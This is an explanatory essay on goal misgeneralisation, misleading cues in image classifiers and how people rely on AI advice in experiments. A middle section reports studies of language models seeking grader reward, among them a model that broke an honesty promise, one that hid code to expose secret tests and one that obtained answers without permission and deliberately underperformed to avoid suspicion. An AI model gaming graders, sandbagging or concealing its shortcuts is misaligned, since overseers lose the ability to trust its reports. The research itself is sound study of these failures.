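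Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it as a failure in which a system in a new situation still has the abilities it would need to do the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other task instead. Here, "goal" describes the system's behaviour and does not imply that the system wants anything. A system that breaks down or acts at random in the new situation has failed to generalise, but it has not misgeneralised a goal.

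The two problems need different fixes. Developers can fix the boat race by changing what earns points. If the points were already right, they have to add training situations in which the wrong goal scores badly, which means they must first think of those situations.

### Image classifiers that used the wrong cue

The most famous example of a model learning the wrong cue is probably a legend, though this kind of failure is real. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it did perfectly on the test pictures but failed in the field. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they disagree about almost every detail and that none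 can be traced to a documented experiment, so the story is not evidence that such failures happen.

Winkler and colleagues (2019) provided better evidence in a study of surgical skin markings in *JAMA Dermatology*. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so pictures of melanomas may contain ink more often than pictures of harmless moles. The researchers tested a neural network already approved for sale in Europe on pictures of 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, in three versions: without ink, with ink, and cropped to remove the surroundings. The accuracy column below is calculated from the published rates.

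| Version of the pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 harmless moles | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 96% | 84% | 17 | 86% |
| With ink | 100% | 46% | 58 | 55% |
| Cropped | 100% | 97% | 3 | 98% |

The moles were the same throughout, so a harder set of patients cannot explain the drop. Maps of which parts of each picture most influenced the result also highlighted the ink. With only 23 melanomas, the study provides little information about sensitivity, but 41 extra false alarms among 107 harmless moles is a large effect. The improvement from cropping suggests that other things around the mole were misleading the network even in pictures without ink.

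Several researchers had reported that software could tell a person's gender from the texture of the iris. In *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (2017), Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer tested this with two precautions that earlier work had not combined. They kept all pictures of each person on the same side of the split between training and testing, so that a classifier could not score well by recognising individuals, and they took account of eye make-up. Mascara darkens and thickens lashes, which often cover part of the iris in photographs. With both precautions, iris texture predicted gender much less well than the earlier papers had suggested. In a 2019 follow-up, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer covered different parts of the pictures and found that most of the useful information was around the eye rather than in the iris.

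In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues, mostly at MIT, looked for cues that no person would recognise. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Classifiers still gave confident answers when 95 percent of a picture was blank, which leaves about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. People shown the remaining pixels could not tell what the picture was. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, pixels near the border were enough for a model to reach a good score.

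This shows that a few scattered pixels are enough for a confident answer. The whole frog might be enough too, so the result does not prove that the classifiers ignore the frog when they can see all of it. But it makes the benchmark score hard to interpret, since a model could get much of that score without doing what a person would call recognising a frog. The researchers also stress that the scattered pixels carry real statistical patterns, not noise. These patterns hold in the test pictures as well as the training pictures, so a larger test from the same collection would not expose the problem.

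### An agent that followed its partner

Shah and colleagues' main example of goal misgeneralisation is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between rounds. It gained a point for each correct sphere, lost one for each wrong sphere, and received its past rewards as an input. In training, it was often accompanied by a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot, and usually got the order right on its first try.

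The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully, losing points, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This was a failure of ability, and the agent lost far fewer points. A competent system with the wrong goal may therefore do an operator more harm than a broken one.

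No reward in training depended on following the bot, so the feedback was correct. The agent also had a side task of predicting the bot's position, which may have made the bot a more prominent cue. That would be consistent with the finding of a broader study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), that salient features drive how agents generalise. Brown and Young tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

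Simpler cases show more clearly how the training data can fit more than one goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps. Agents trained only on 25-step rounds kept collecting shields in longer rounds after the monsters were gone, and so missed apples. Agents trained on 100-step rounds experienced some situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

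The same thing happened with Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, without any extra training. The researchers gave it ten worked examples of evaluating sums such as $x+y-3$. Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. It then coped well with sums that had one or three unknowns, but when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked for the value of 6. The ten examples fitted a rule of always asking before answering just as well as a rule of asking only when necessary.

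It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. InstructGPT, a 2022 model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted everything the human raters had rewarded. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first, and they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. Settling it would require the ratings, which operators rarely have for a model they bought from another company.

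### Language models that follow the grader

Developers now train language models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could therefore learn the wrong goal of doing whatever the grader rewards, which would score well on almost every task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves the same as one that follows their intent, so scores cannot distinguish the two.

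The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They made two copies of the same model and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news stories and training manuals. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then shifts towards what its grader is said to reward, the belief about the grader is the likely cause.

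The conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's matters because, when earlier documents mentioned only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone shared it. A model that adopted the grader's favourite coding style could then have been trying to please the user rather than the grader.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one coding test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of roughly 300 attempts in which the model broke it.

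| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For most comparisons the paper uses log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates, the gap is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

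The effect of believing that the grader rewards completion grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. This belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training.

The late model already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader liked honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early model's rate well below its starting point, and the researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent, whatever the grader preferred. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

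The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader's style over that of users or leadership tended to rise during training, though not equally in every test. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. In short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. Another version, trained to cheat on tests, shifted towards the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

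It is uncertain whether other models trained this way would show the same trend. In December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking. The o3 versions were also not the product that OpenAI released.

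Other evidence suggests that recent models target their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal a task's secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

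In that last case the model's written reasoning revealed what it was doing, but developers can't count on this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

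### Why such traits spread in training

A behaviour spreads in reinforcement learning if it earns more than its alternatives, but also only if the model already shows it sometimes, since training cannot reward what never happens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, puts this in a formula borrowed in spirit from population genetics. If a share $\pi$ of attempts show the behaviour, and those attempts beat the average for the same task by $\bar A$ standard deviations, then each batch of training raises the behaviour's weight by

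$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. The developers found that they could predict how behaviours would change more accurately from the starting share and the reward advantage together than from the starting share alone.

Consider a choice between two behaviours whose rewards differ by a fixed $g$ standard deviations. The better-paid one beats the average by $(1-\pi)g$, and the other falls short of it by $\pi g$. Subtracting one change in weight from the other gives the change in log-odds per batch:

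$$\Delta L=2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

The average training update toward a rewarded behaviour is about 25 times as large when the behaviour appears in half of attempts as when it appears in 1 percent, so the behaviour takes about three and a half times as long to grow from 1 to 10 percent as from 10 to 90 percent. A developer who checks partway through training and finds an unwanted behaviour in 2 percent of attempts could easily mistake it for a rare quirk.

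Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. If a model makes 1,000 training attempts in one environment, training can reinforce a trick that works only there up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced at most ten times, but working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced in all 1,000 attempts. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model, reaches a similar result: even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety can make it dominant.

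This complicates the usual remedy of varying the training. Varied training stopped the agent from hoarding shields because some of the new rounds had no monsters, and hoarding scored badly in them. But a model that follows the grader, and reads it correctly, never scores badly in training, because the grader sets the score. Højmark and colleagues make the same point and conclude that adding more situations is not enough.

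### How often scores and goals separate in use

None of these experiments measures how often a working system fails its operator in this way. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples reveal little about how common it is. In a companion article, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) asked other researchers to study how likely it is in practice.

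The rate of such failures in use is $s\times w$, where $s$ is the share of cases in which the cue and the intended task lead to different answers, and $w$ is the chance that the system goes wrong in those cases. A laboratory experiment usually sets $s$ to 1 and measures $w$. Winkler and colleagues inked every mole, and the ink added false alarms for 38 percent of the harmless ones. In a clinic that inks one harmless mole in ten before photographing it, the ink would add about 4 false alarms per 100 harmless moles, if those moles resemble the ones in the study. It would add none if the clinic took its photographs before inking.

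For language models, $s$ is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the situations in which pleasing a grader and serving a user require different behavior. Højmark and colleagues report that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, on tests designed to elicit such reasoning. They also cite signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Neither figure comes from a sample of user requests. Evaluations of models on real jobs come closer to such a sample, though one can't tell from a grade alone whether a bad result came from a wrong goal or a lack of skill.

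An operator could estimate the rate of this kind of failure directly by checking a random sample of real uses, but the sample would need to be large. Even if 300 uses contain no such failure, the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent, which may be too high for an agent that pages doctors or moves money.

### When the wrong cue is a good predictor

An operator might reasonably reply that a cue is wrong only if it stops working. Carter and colleagues concede that their scattered pixels are valid patterns in the benchmark. Ink does correlate with melanoma in a clinic where dermatologists mark suspicious lesions. If the alarm predicts deterioration from blood-test orders, and nurses order blood tests for patients who are deteriorating, the hospital has no obvious reason to object.

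A cue can predict well across a whole data set and still be useless in practice. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients only by which institution took the X-ray gave an AUROC of 0.86, and the networks could identify the institution almost perfectly. But this cue can't help a doctor at either institution tell which patients have pneumonia, because it is the same for every patient there. Within either institution, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. When the researchers made pneumonia ten times as common in the data from one institution as in the data from the other, scores on the pooled test rose, but the improvement did not carry over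 to a third institution.

So an alarm's usefulness depends on what the operator already knows. A nurse who orders a blood test because she is worried about a patient learns nothing new from an alarm based on that order. The same alarm might help an intensive care doctor elsewhere in the building, who has no other way of learning which nurses are worried about which patients. Similarly, software that reacts to ink cannot give an independent second opinion to the dermatologist who applied the ink, even in a clinic where ink predicts melanoma perfectly.

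Installing the software can also make a cue invalid, even if the cue was valid in every record the hospital owns. If nurses come to trust the alarm and order fewer precautionary tests, the alarm loses the information it relied on. Maier and colleagues call this kind of feedback performativity.

The hospital can settle much of this with data it can collect. It can take stored cases, delete the blood-test orders, leave the vital signs unchanged and see how much the risk scores change. It can then measure the alarm's sensitivity among patients for whom nobody had ordered a test, since these are the patients the nurses have not yet noticed. If the alarm catches few of them, its overall score mostly reflects the nurses' own vigilance. The hospital would have to repeat the measurement after some months of use to find out whether the cue keeps working.

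## Experiments with people: what users believe and when they rely on the system

Even an alarm that responds to the right signs can help patients only through the nurses who hear it. How often a nurse and the alarm together reach the right judgment depends on what she does when the alarm is right and on what she does when it is wrong. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $r$ the chance that the person's final judgment is right when the system is right, and $w$ the chance that it is right when the system is wrong. Their joint accuracy is

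$$J=a\,r+(1-a)\,w.$$

Suppose the system is 93 percent accurate, and the nurse ends up right in 99 percent of the cases it gets right and 20 percent of the cases it gets wrong. Then

$$J=0.93\times0.99+0.07\times0.20\approx0.935.$$

The pair does slightly better than the system alone, but a nurse who is right 95 percent of the time by herself would do better without it. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, she would be right by herself in about 95 percent of the cases it gets wrong. Working with the system lowers that to 20 percent, while raising her accuracy on the other cases only from 95 to 99 percent.

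Accepting every correct output would not be enough to make up the loss, because the pair would still score only 94.4 percent. To match the nurse working alone, she would have to be right in about 42 percent of the cases the system gets wrong. The pair beats the system alone when

$$(1-a)\,w>a\,(1-r),$$

which means that she corrects more of its errors than she spoils of its right answers. At 93 percent accuracy, spoiling one right answer in a hundred cancels the benefit of correcting 13 errors in a hundred, because right answers are so much more common. Nobody can work out $r$ and $w$ by testing the nurse and the system separately. Researchers have to watch people use the system, including when it is wrong.

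### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran an experiment with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, and the university's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) calls it one of the largest of its kind.

Each participant judged ten historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, it also showed an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations marking relevant data, both, or neither. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to the others.

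The researchers report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages appear to measure how well participants separated emergencies from other patients. For example, if unaided participants rate emergencies three points more concerning than other cases on average, a 60 percent improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 percent loss closes the gap, and a 120 percent loss means that participants rate emergencies as slightly less concerning than other cases.

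Participants without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm did poorly on. When participants used the AI, its misleading predictions overrode what they could have worked out for themselves, so the pair did not combine their strengths as the separate results might have suggested. In follow-up analyses, the researchers found that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. They conclude that the AI changed how people thought about the patients, and that laziness or deliberate delegation does not explain the result. That is plausible, but concern ratings are only indirect evidence of what participants were thinking.

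Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than predictions. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that it overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Performance collapsed even when the annotated data did not support the wrong prediction. The annotations might have had more effect alongside a less conspicuous prediction, but the experiment did not test one.

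Nurses may still be better off with the tool. Suppose its predictions are right for 93 percent of patients, and that every right prediction makes nurses 60 percent better at telling emergencies from other cases while every wrong one makes them 108 percent worse. By a rough calculation, nurses would be about 48 percent better on average. The average effect would become harmful only if more than a third of predictions were misleading. But the average includes many patients whom the tool helps a little and a few for whom it turns a correct judgment into a dangerous one. The study used ten cases chosen from across the whole range of AI performance to expose those few, so it cannot show how common such patients are on a ward. It also included too few licensed nurses to show much about how experienced staff would respond.

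### Why explanations often fail to help

An explanation should help people catch an AI's errors. If an AI calls a review positive because of the word "great", but the reviewer wrote "a great disappointment", a person who sees the explanation can spot the mistake. In several experiments before 2020, people did better with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone, which seemed to confirm that explanations help.

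Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two together. The accuracies in three of the experiments were as follows.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
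| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In tasks like these, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, even if it makes them no better at spotting errors. For judging hotel reviews, the AI alone would have been more accurate than people working with it.

Bansal and colleagues therefore designed tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 participants online. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. In the simplest version with AI help, participants saw its answer and its confidence. In others they also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words from the review. Participants earned more for each right answer,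 and those judging reviews got a bonus if they passed 90 percent, which they could not do by blindly following the AI.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent and the AI alone scored 84, but people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89. People with the AI's help also outscored both people alone and the AI alone on the other tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve the scores. On the beer reviews, people scored 88 percent when the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted.

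On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right ($r$ in the formula) and less accurate when it was wrong ($w$). With an AI that is 84 percent accurate, a gain of one point in $r$ offsets a loss of about five points in $w$, so explanations can make people much worse at catching errors without lowering the joint score. At 93 percent accuracy, the same gain would offset a loss of 13 points.

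To see whether better explanations would help, the team also tested some that a person had written or chosen, but these didn't significantly improve scores either. The team then tried adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and for both answers when it was unsure. These made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but didn't significantly improve scores, since doubting the AI's answer only helps people who can find a better one.

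When the AI was wrong about the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw an explanation scored 5 percent higher than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were obvious to people working alone, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing a few. If so, people may find it easier to work with a system that makes obvious mistakes than with one whose mistakes look sensible.

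### Showing confidence

A confidence score is simpler than an explanation and shows the user more directly when to be careful. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores with 72 people, who predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions, seeing the AI's information only after making their own prediction. They then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five levels of AI confidence, so that the AI was often unsure.

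People who saw the AI's confidence scores trusted it more selectively. They adopted its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, and seemed to do so less often when it was below 60. People who did not see the scores trusted it about equally at every confidence level. The ward needs this kind of calibrated trust, which varies from case to case. The pattern held even when participants had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the AI's prediction.

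Participants' accuracy did not improve, though. Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the AI 75 percent, and the cases where the AI had low confidence were hard for people as well. Even at the lowest confidence level, people were less accurate than the AI, so a participant who rejected a low-confidence prediction usually had no better answer. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more could rarely change the result.

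Confidence scores can therefore improve a nurse's trust in the alarm without helping any patients. They are useful if she has information that the alarm lacks, for example that a patient has become confused since the last chart entry. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by training a second version of the AI without marital status, which every participant could see. They told the people who worked with this version what it was missing, but this made no clear difference. This version was still 83 percent accurate on ordinary cases, compared with 84 percent for the full version, so knowing marital status may have given people too small an advantage.

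The team also tested explanations that showed how much each fact about the person had pushed the prediction up or down. The explanations improved neither calibration nor accuracy, but only nine people saw them, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The result is more convincing alongside Bansal and colleagues' much larger experiment, which also found no overall gain.

### Learning where a system fails

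People can also learn from experience which cases a system gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game about an assembly line. Players decided whether each object was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so players could not rely on their own skill and could do well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

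At these prices, a player should accept advice that is more than 80 percent likely to be right. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 7 percent of objects, all of them small circles. A player who accepts everything earns an average of

$$0.93\times4-0.07\times16=2.60\text{ cents}$$

per object. One who has noticed the problem with small circles earns 3.72 cents. The system is 93 percent accurate for both of them, and boundary awareness makes one of them 43 percent richer.

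Players did learn when Marvin was wrong, but not directly. One player first noticed that Marvin was wrong about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. Most of this player's mistakes came before about round 45. With equally accurate systems, groups of players earned less when the pattern of errors was more complicated, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally also when the objects had more features.

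Players found unreliable error patterns even harder to learn. When Marvin was always right outside the problem group and usually wrong inside it, players improved with time. In another version, it was wrong 85 percent of the time inside the group and 15 percent of the time outside. Players should have accepted its advice outside the group, but the share who made the best choice stayed close to half and barely improved. Real systems usually make errors both inside and outside the problem group. Each version had only 25 players, and the results may overstate how well people do, because the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying.

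What people learn about a system can become wrong when its developers improve it. In another experiment from the same group, which Bansal and colleagues summarise, a more accurate update hurt the team when it introduced errors on cases that the old version had got right. Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 93 to 95 percent by fixing all the small circles, but now it is wrong about 5 percent of objects, all of them large squares. The experienced player goes on checking small circles, which is no longer necessary, and accepts the advice about large squares. Her average earnings fall from 3.72 cents to

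$$0.88\times4-0.05\times16=2.72\text{ cents.}$$

The group calls an update backward compatible if it stays right wherever the old version was right. Developers can train for this, though the system may lose some accuracy. They can instead tell users what has changed, which is easier for small circles than for a general-purpose language model.

### Is the most accurate system the best partner?

If a user ignores a system's doubtful answers, the accuracy of those answers doesn't affect the result. A developer could therefore give up some accuracy on them to gain more on the answers the user relies on. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) worked out when this would improve the result. The study simulated users who always make the most beneficial choice, and no people took part.

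Let a right decision earn 1 point and a wrong one lose $\beta$ points. The user can accept the system's answer, which has a chance $p$ of being right, or spend an effort worth $\lambda$ points to solve the case with accuracy $h$. Accepting is at least as good when

$$p-(1-p)\beta\ge h-(1-h)\beta-\lambda,$$

which simplifies to

$$p\ge h-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

For a perfect user with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the threshold is 75 percent. Below that, the user solves the case and earns half a point regardless of the system's answer.

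The researchers then trained models to maximise the team's expected score instead of the models' own accuracy. On an invented data set designed to show the effect, a simple model's accuracy fell from 86 to 69 percent, but the points the team earned rose from 0.59 to 0.65 per case.

Results on real data were much less encouraging. The team tried two kinds of model on records of lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected scores, which use the model's own confidence, mostly rose, but the points earned fell in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For credit risk and reoffending, the new score was exactly 0.50, which is what the user would earn by solving every case alone. Training had apparently settled on models too unsure for anyone to accept their answers. A more exhaustive search on simplified versions of the same data found models that earned more than the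 accurate ones on two of the four datasets, but by less than 0.01 points per case.

An operator choosing between two products should compare their accuracy on the cases where staff will act on the answer. A hospital, for example, shouldn't buy a less accurate alarm in the hope that staff will work better with it.

### Telling people about a system's limits

The experiments from 2019 and 2020 used simple classifiers and hired workers, but giving people an accurate picture of a system has also proved hard in more recent ones. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether it helps to tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. They recruited 418 people in the UK, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and region, and showed them an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. Each person saw 15 cases, each with a melanoma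 score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction.

Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. Some saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fullest introduction also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction for the same mole.

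Whether the examples were good or bad made no difference to trust. Participants who had learned about the limitations rated individual predictions differently from those who had seen no examples, but the effect on calibration was inconsistent across measures. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no effect after the researchers accounted for differences between people, such as their tendency to trust AI. Average trust in the predictions was about 70 out of 100.

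Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, which is less surprising given that only the researchers knew the true diagnoses. People judging moles had to guess from the display whether they had been right, whereas Marvin's players found out after every round. Many real users are in the same position as the people judging moles. A patient who photographs a mole at home may not learn for months, if ever, whether the app was right.

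Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases. On average, the set explained 31 percent of the variation in how well people's trust in the predictions matched the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3 percent. But some of this difference comes from how they measured the match. They calculated the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance, usually its performance on the set each person saw, so the distance would have varied between sets even if everyone had rated every prediction 70. In the ratings themselves, the set explained about 6 percent of the variation and the introduction about 5 percent.

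Users' trust in a model may depend less on its published accuracy than on what they experience. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments on how laypeople's trust depends on a model's stated accuracy and on the accuracy they observe. Ventura and colleagues, summarising this kind of research, write that observed accuracy often has the stronger influence, though early impressions can also last. On the ward, a quiet first month could therefore do more to convince nurses that the alarm is safe than the 93 percent figure they heard in training.

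Software could in principle correct users' trust while they work. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that estimates how trustworthy it is and how much its user trusts it, and intervenes when the two estimates are too far apart. The paper reports 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. The chatbot's estimate of its own trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score, with no evidence about the task at hand, which is the same mistake the nurses made. Its estimate of the user's trust depended mostly on whether the user adopted its answers, which measures reliance more than trust. The chatbot was designed to offer explanations when users appeared to trust it too much, but in all six cases observed, the gap narrowed through corrections to its answers. Because there were so few cases and the software produced both estimates, this result is only a lead for further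 experiments.

### When users misjudge whether a tool helps

Operators often decide whether to keep a tool by asking the people who use it. A trial that the evaluator METR published in July 2025 shows that users' answers can be badly wrong. According to AI Frontiers, software developers took 19 percent longer to complete their tasks when they had access to AI tools, but believed they had finished 20 percent faster. If "20 percent faster" means a fifth less time, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, and the developers thought it had taken about 80.

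Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown does not show how they affect developers' speed now. The error in the developers' beliefs may have lasted longer, because better tools do not make people better at estimating how long a job would have taken without them. A developer who has finished a task with the tool cannot do it afresh without the tool to compare the times. The developers in METR's trial were wrong about the direction of the effect, so even if they had all voted to keep the tool, their employer would have learned little about whether it saved time.

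This differs from misjudging a single answer. A developer might reject every faulty suggestion and still lose time reading and fixing them, yet $r$ and $w$ would look excellent because joint accuracy leaves out the time and effort it takes to reach an answer. A hospital that measured only whether nurses made the right decision could likewise overlook that an alarm helps them with one patient while keeping them from three others.

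### What laboratory tasks leave out

A mistake about a beer review cost a participant 5 cents, whereas a nurse who misses a deteriorating patient knows that patient and may face an inquiry. Higher stakes could make her check the alarm more carefully, or make her more reluctant to overrule it because she might have to explain why. We can't tell which from experiments where a mistake costs a few cents.

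The experiments are also short. The review task took 13 minutes on average, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment took about half an hour. Marvin's players needed dozens of rounds to learn one simple pattern, so short experiments may make people look worse at learning than they are. Short experiments also can't show whether people stop checking a system after long use, as a nurse might after a year of working with the same alarm.

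A highly accurate system also gives its users few chances to learn. If each case is independent, someone who sees 15 cases from a 93 percent accurate system has about a one in three chance of seeing no errors at all:

$$0.93^{15}\approx0.34.$$

Most of these experiments used systems that made mistakes much more often than a system with 93 percent accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' AI was wrong a quarter of the time, and Bansal and colleagues' answered about 35 percent of the logic questions incorrectly. Their participants therefore had more practice with errors and more reason to stay alert than most users of a good system. For a system at 93 percent, $w$ might be lower than the laboratory results suggest.

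Most participants were also novices at the task. This probably matters, because a person can correct an AI only by knowing something it doesn't. People hired online to guess incomes know less about their task than nurses know about patients. But Morey and colleagues write in their AI Frontiers article that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who can recover from its errors.

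### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

In all these experiments, the researchers know the right answer. Benk and Sokol argue that such experiments are therefore a poor guide to many of the decisions for which people now use AI. They distinguish between small-world problems, in which the possible situations and outcomes are known, and large-world problems, in which some are unknown or unknowable. The distinction draws on the work of Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, who thought it would be ridiculous to apply expected-utility calculations to large-world problems. Predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 is a small-world problem, but deciding whether a frail patient should go to intensive care is much closer to a large-world problem, even if an AI can accurately predict how likely she is to survive there.

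Benk and Sokol say that researchers often reduce large problems to small ones so that they can measure trust. A patient's future, for example, becomes a choice between two labels, and the experiment tests whether the doctor accepts the right one. This hides the possibility that the doctor and the AI are working on different problems. The AI may also change what people want. If a patient's family hears repeatedly about her chances of survival, they may come to care less about whether she can go home, and the advice can then no longer be judged against a fixed goal.

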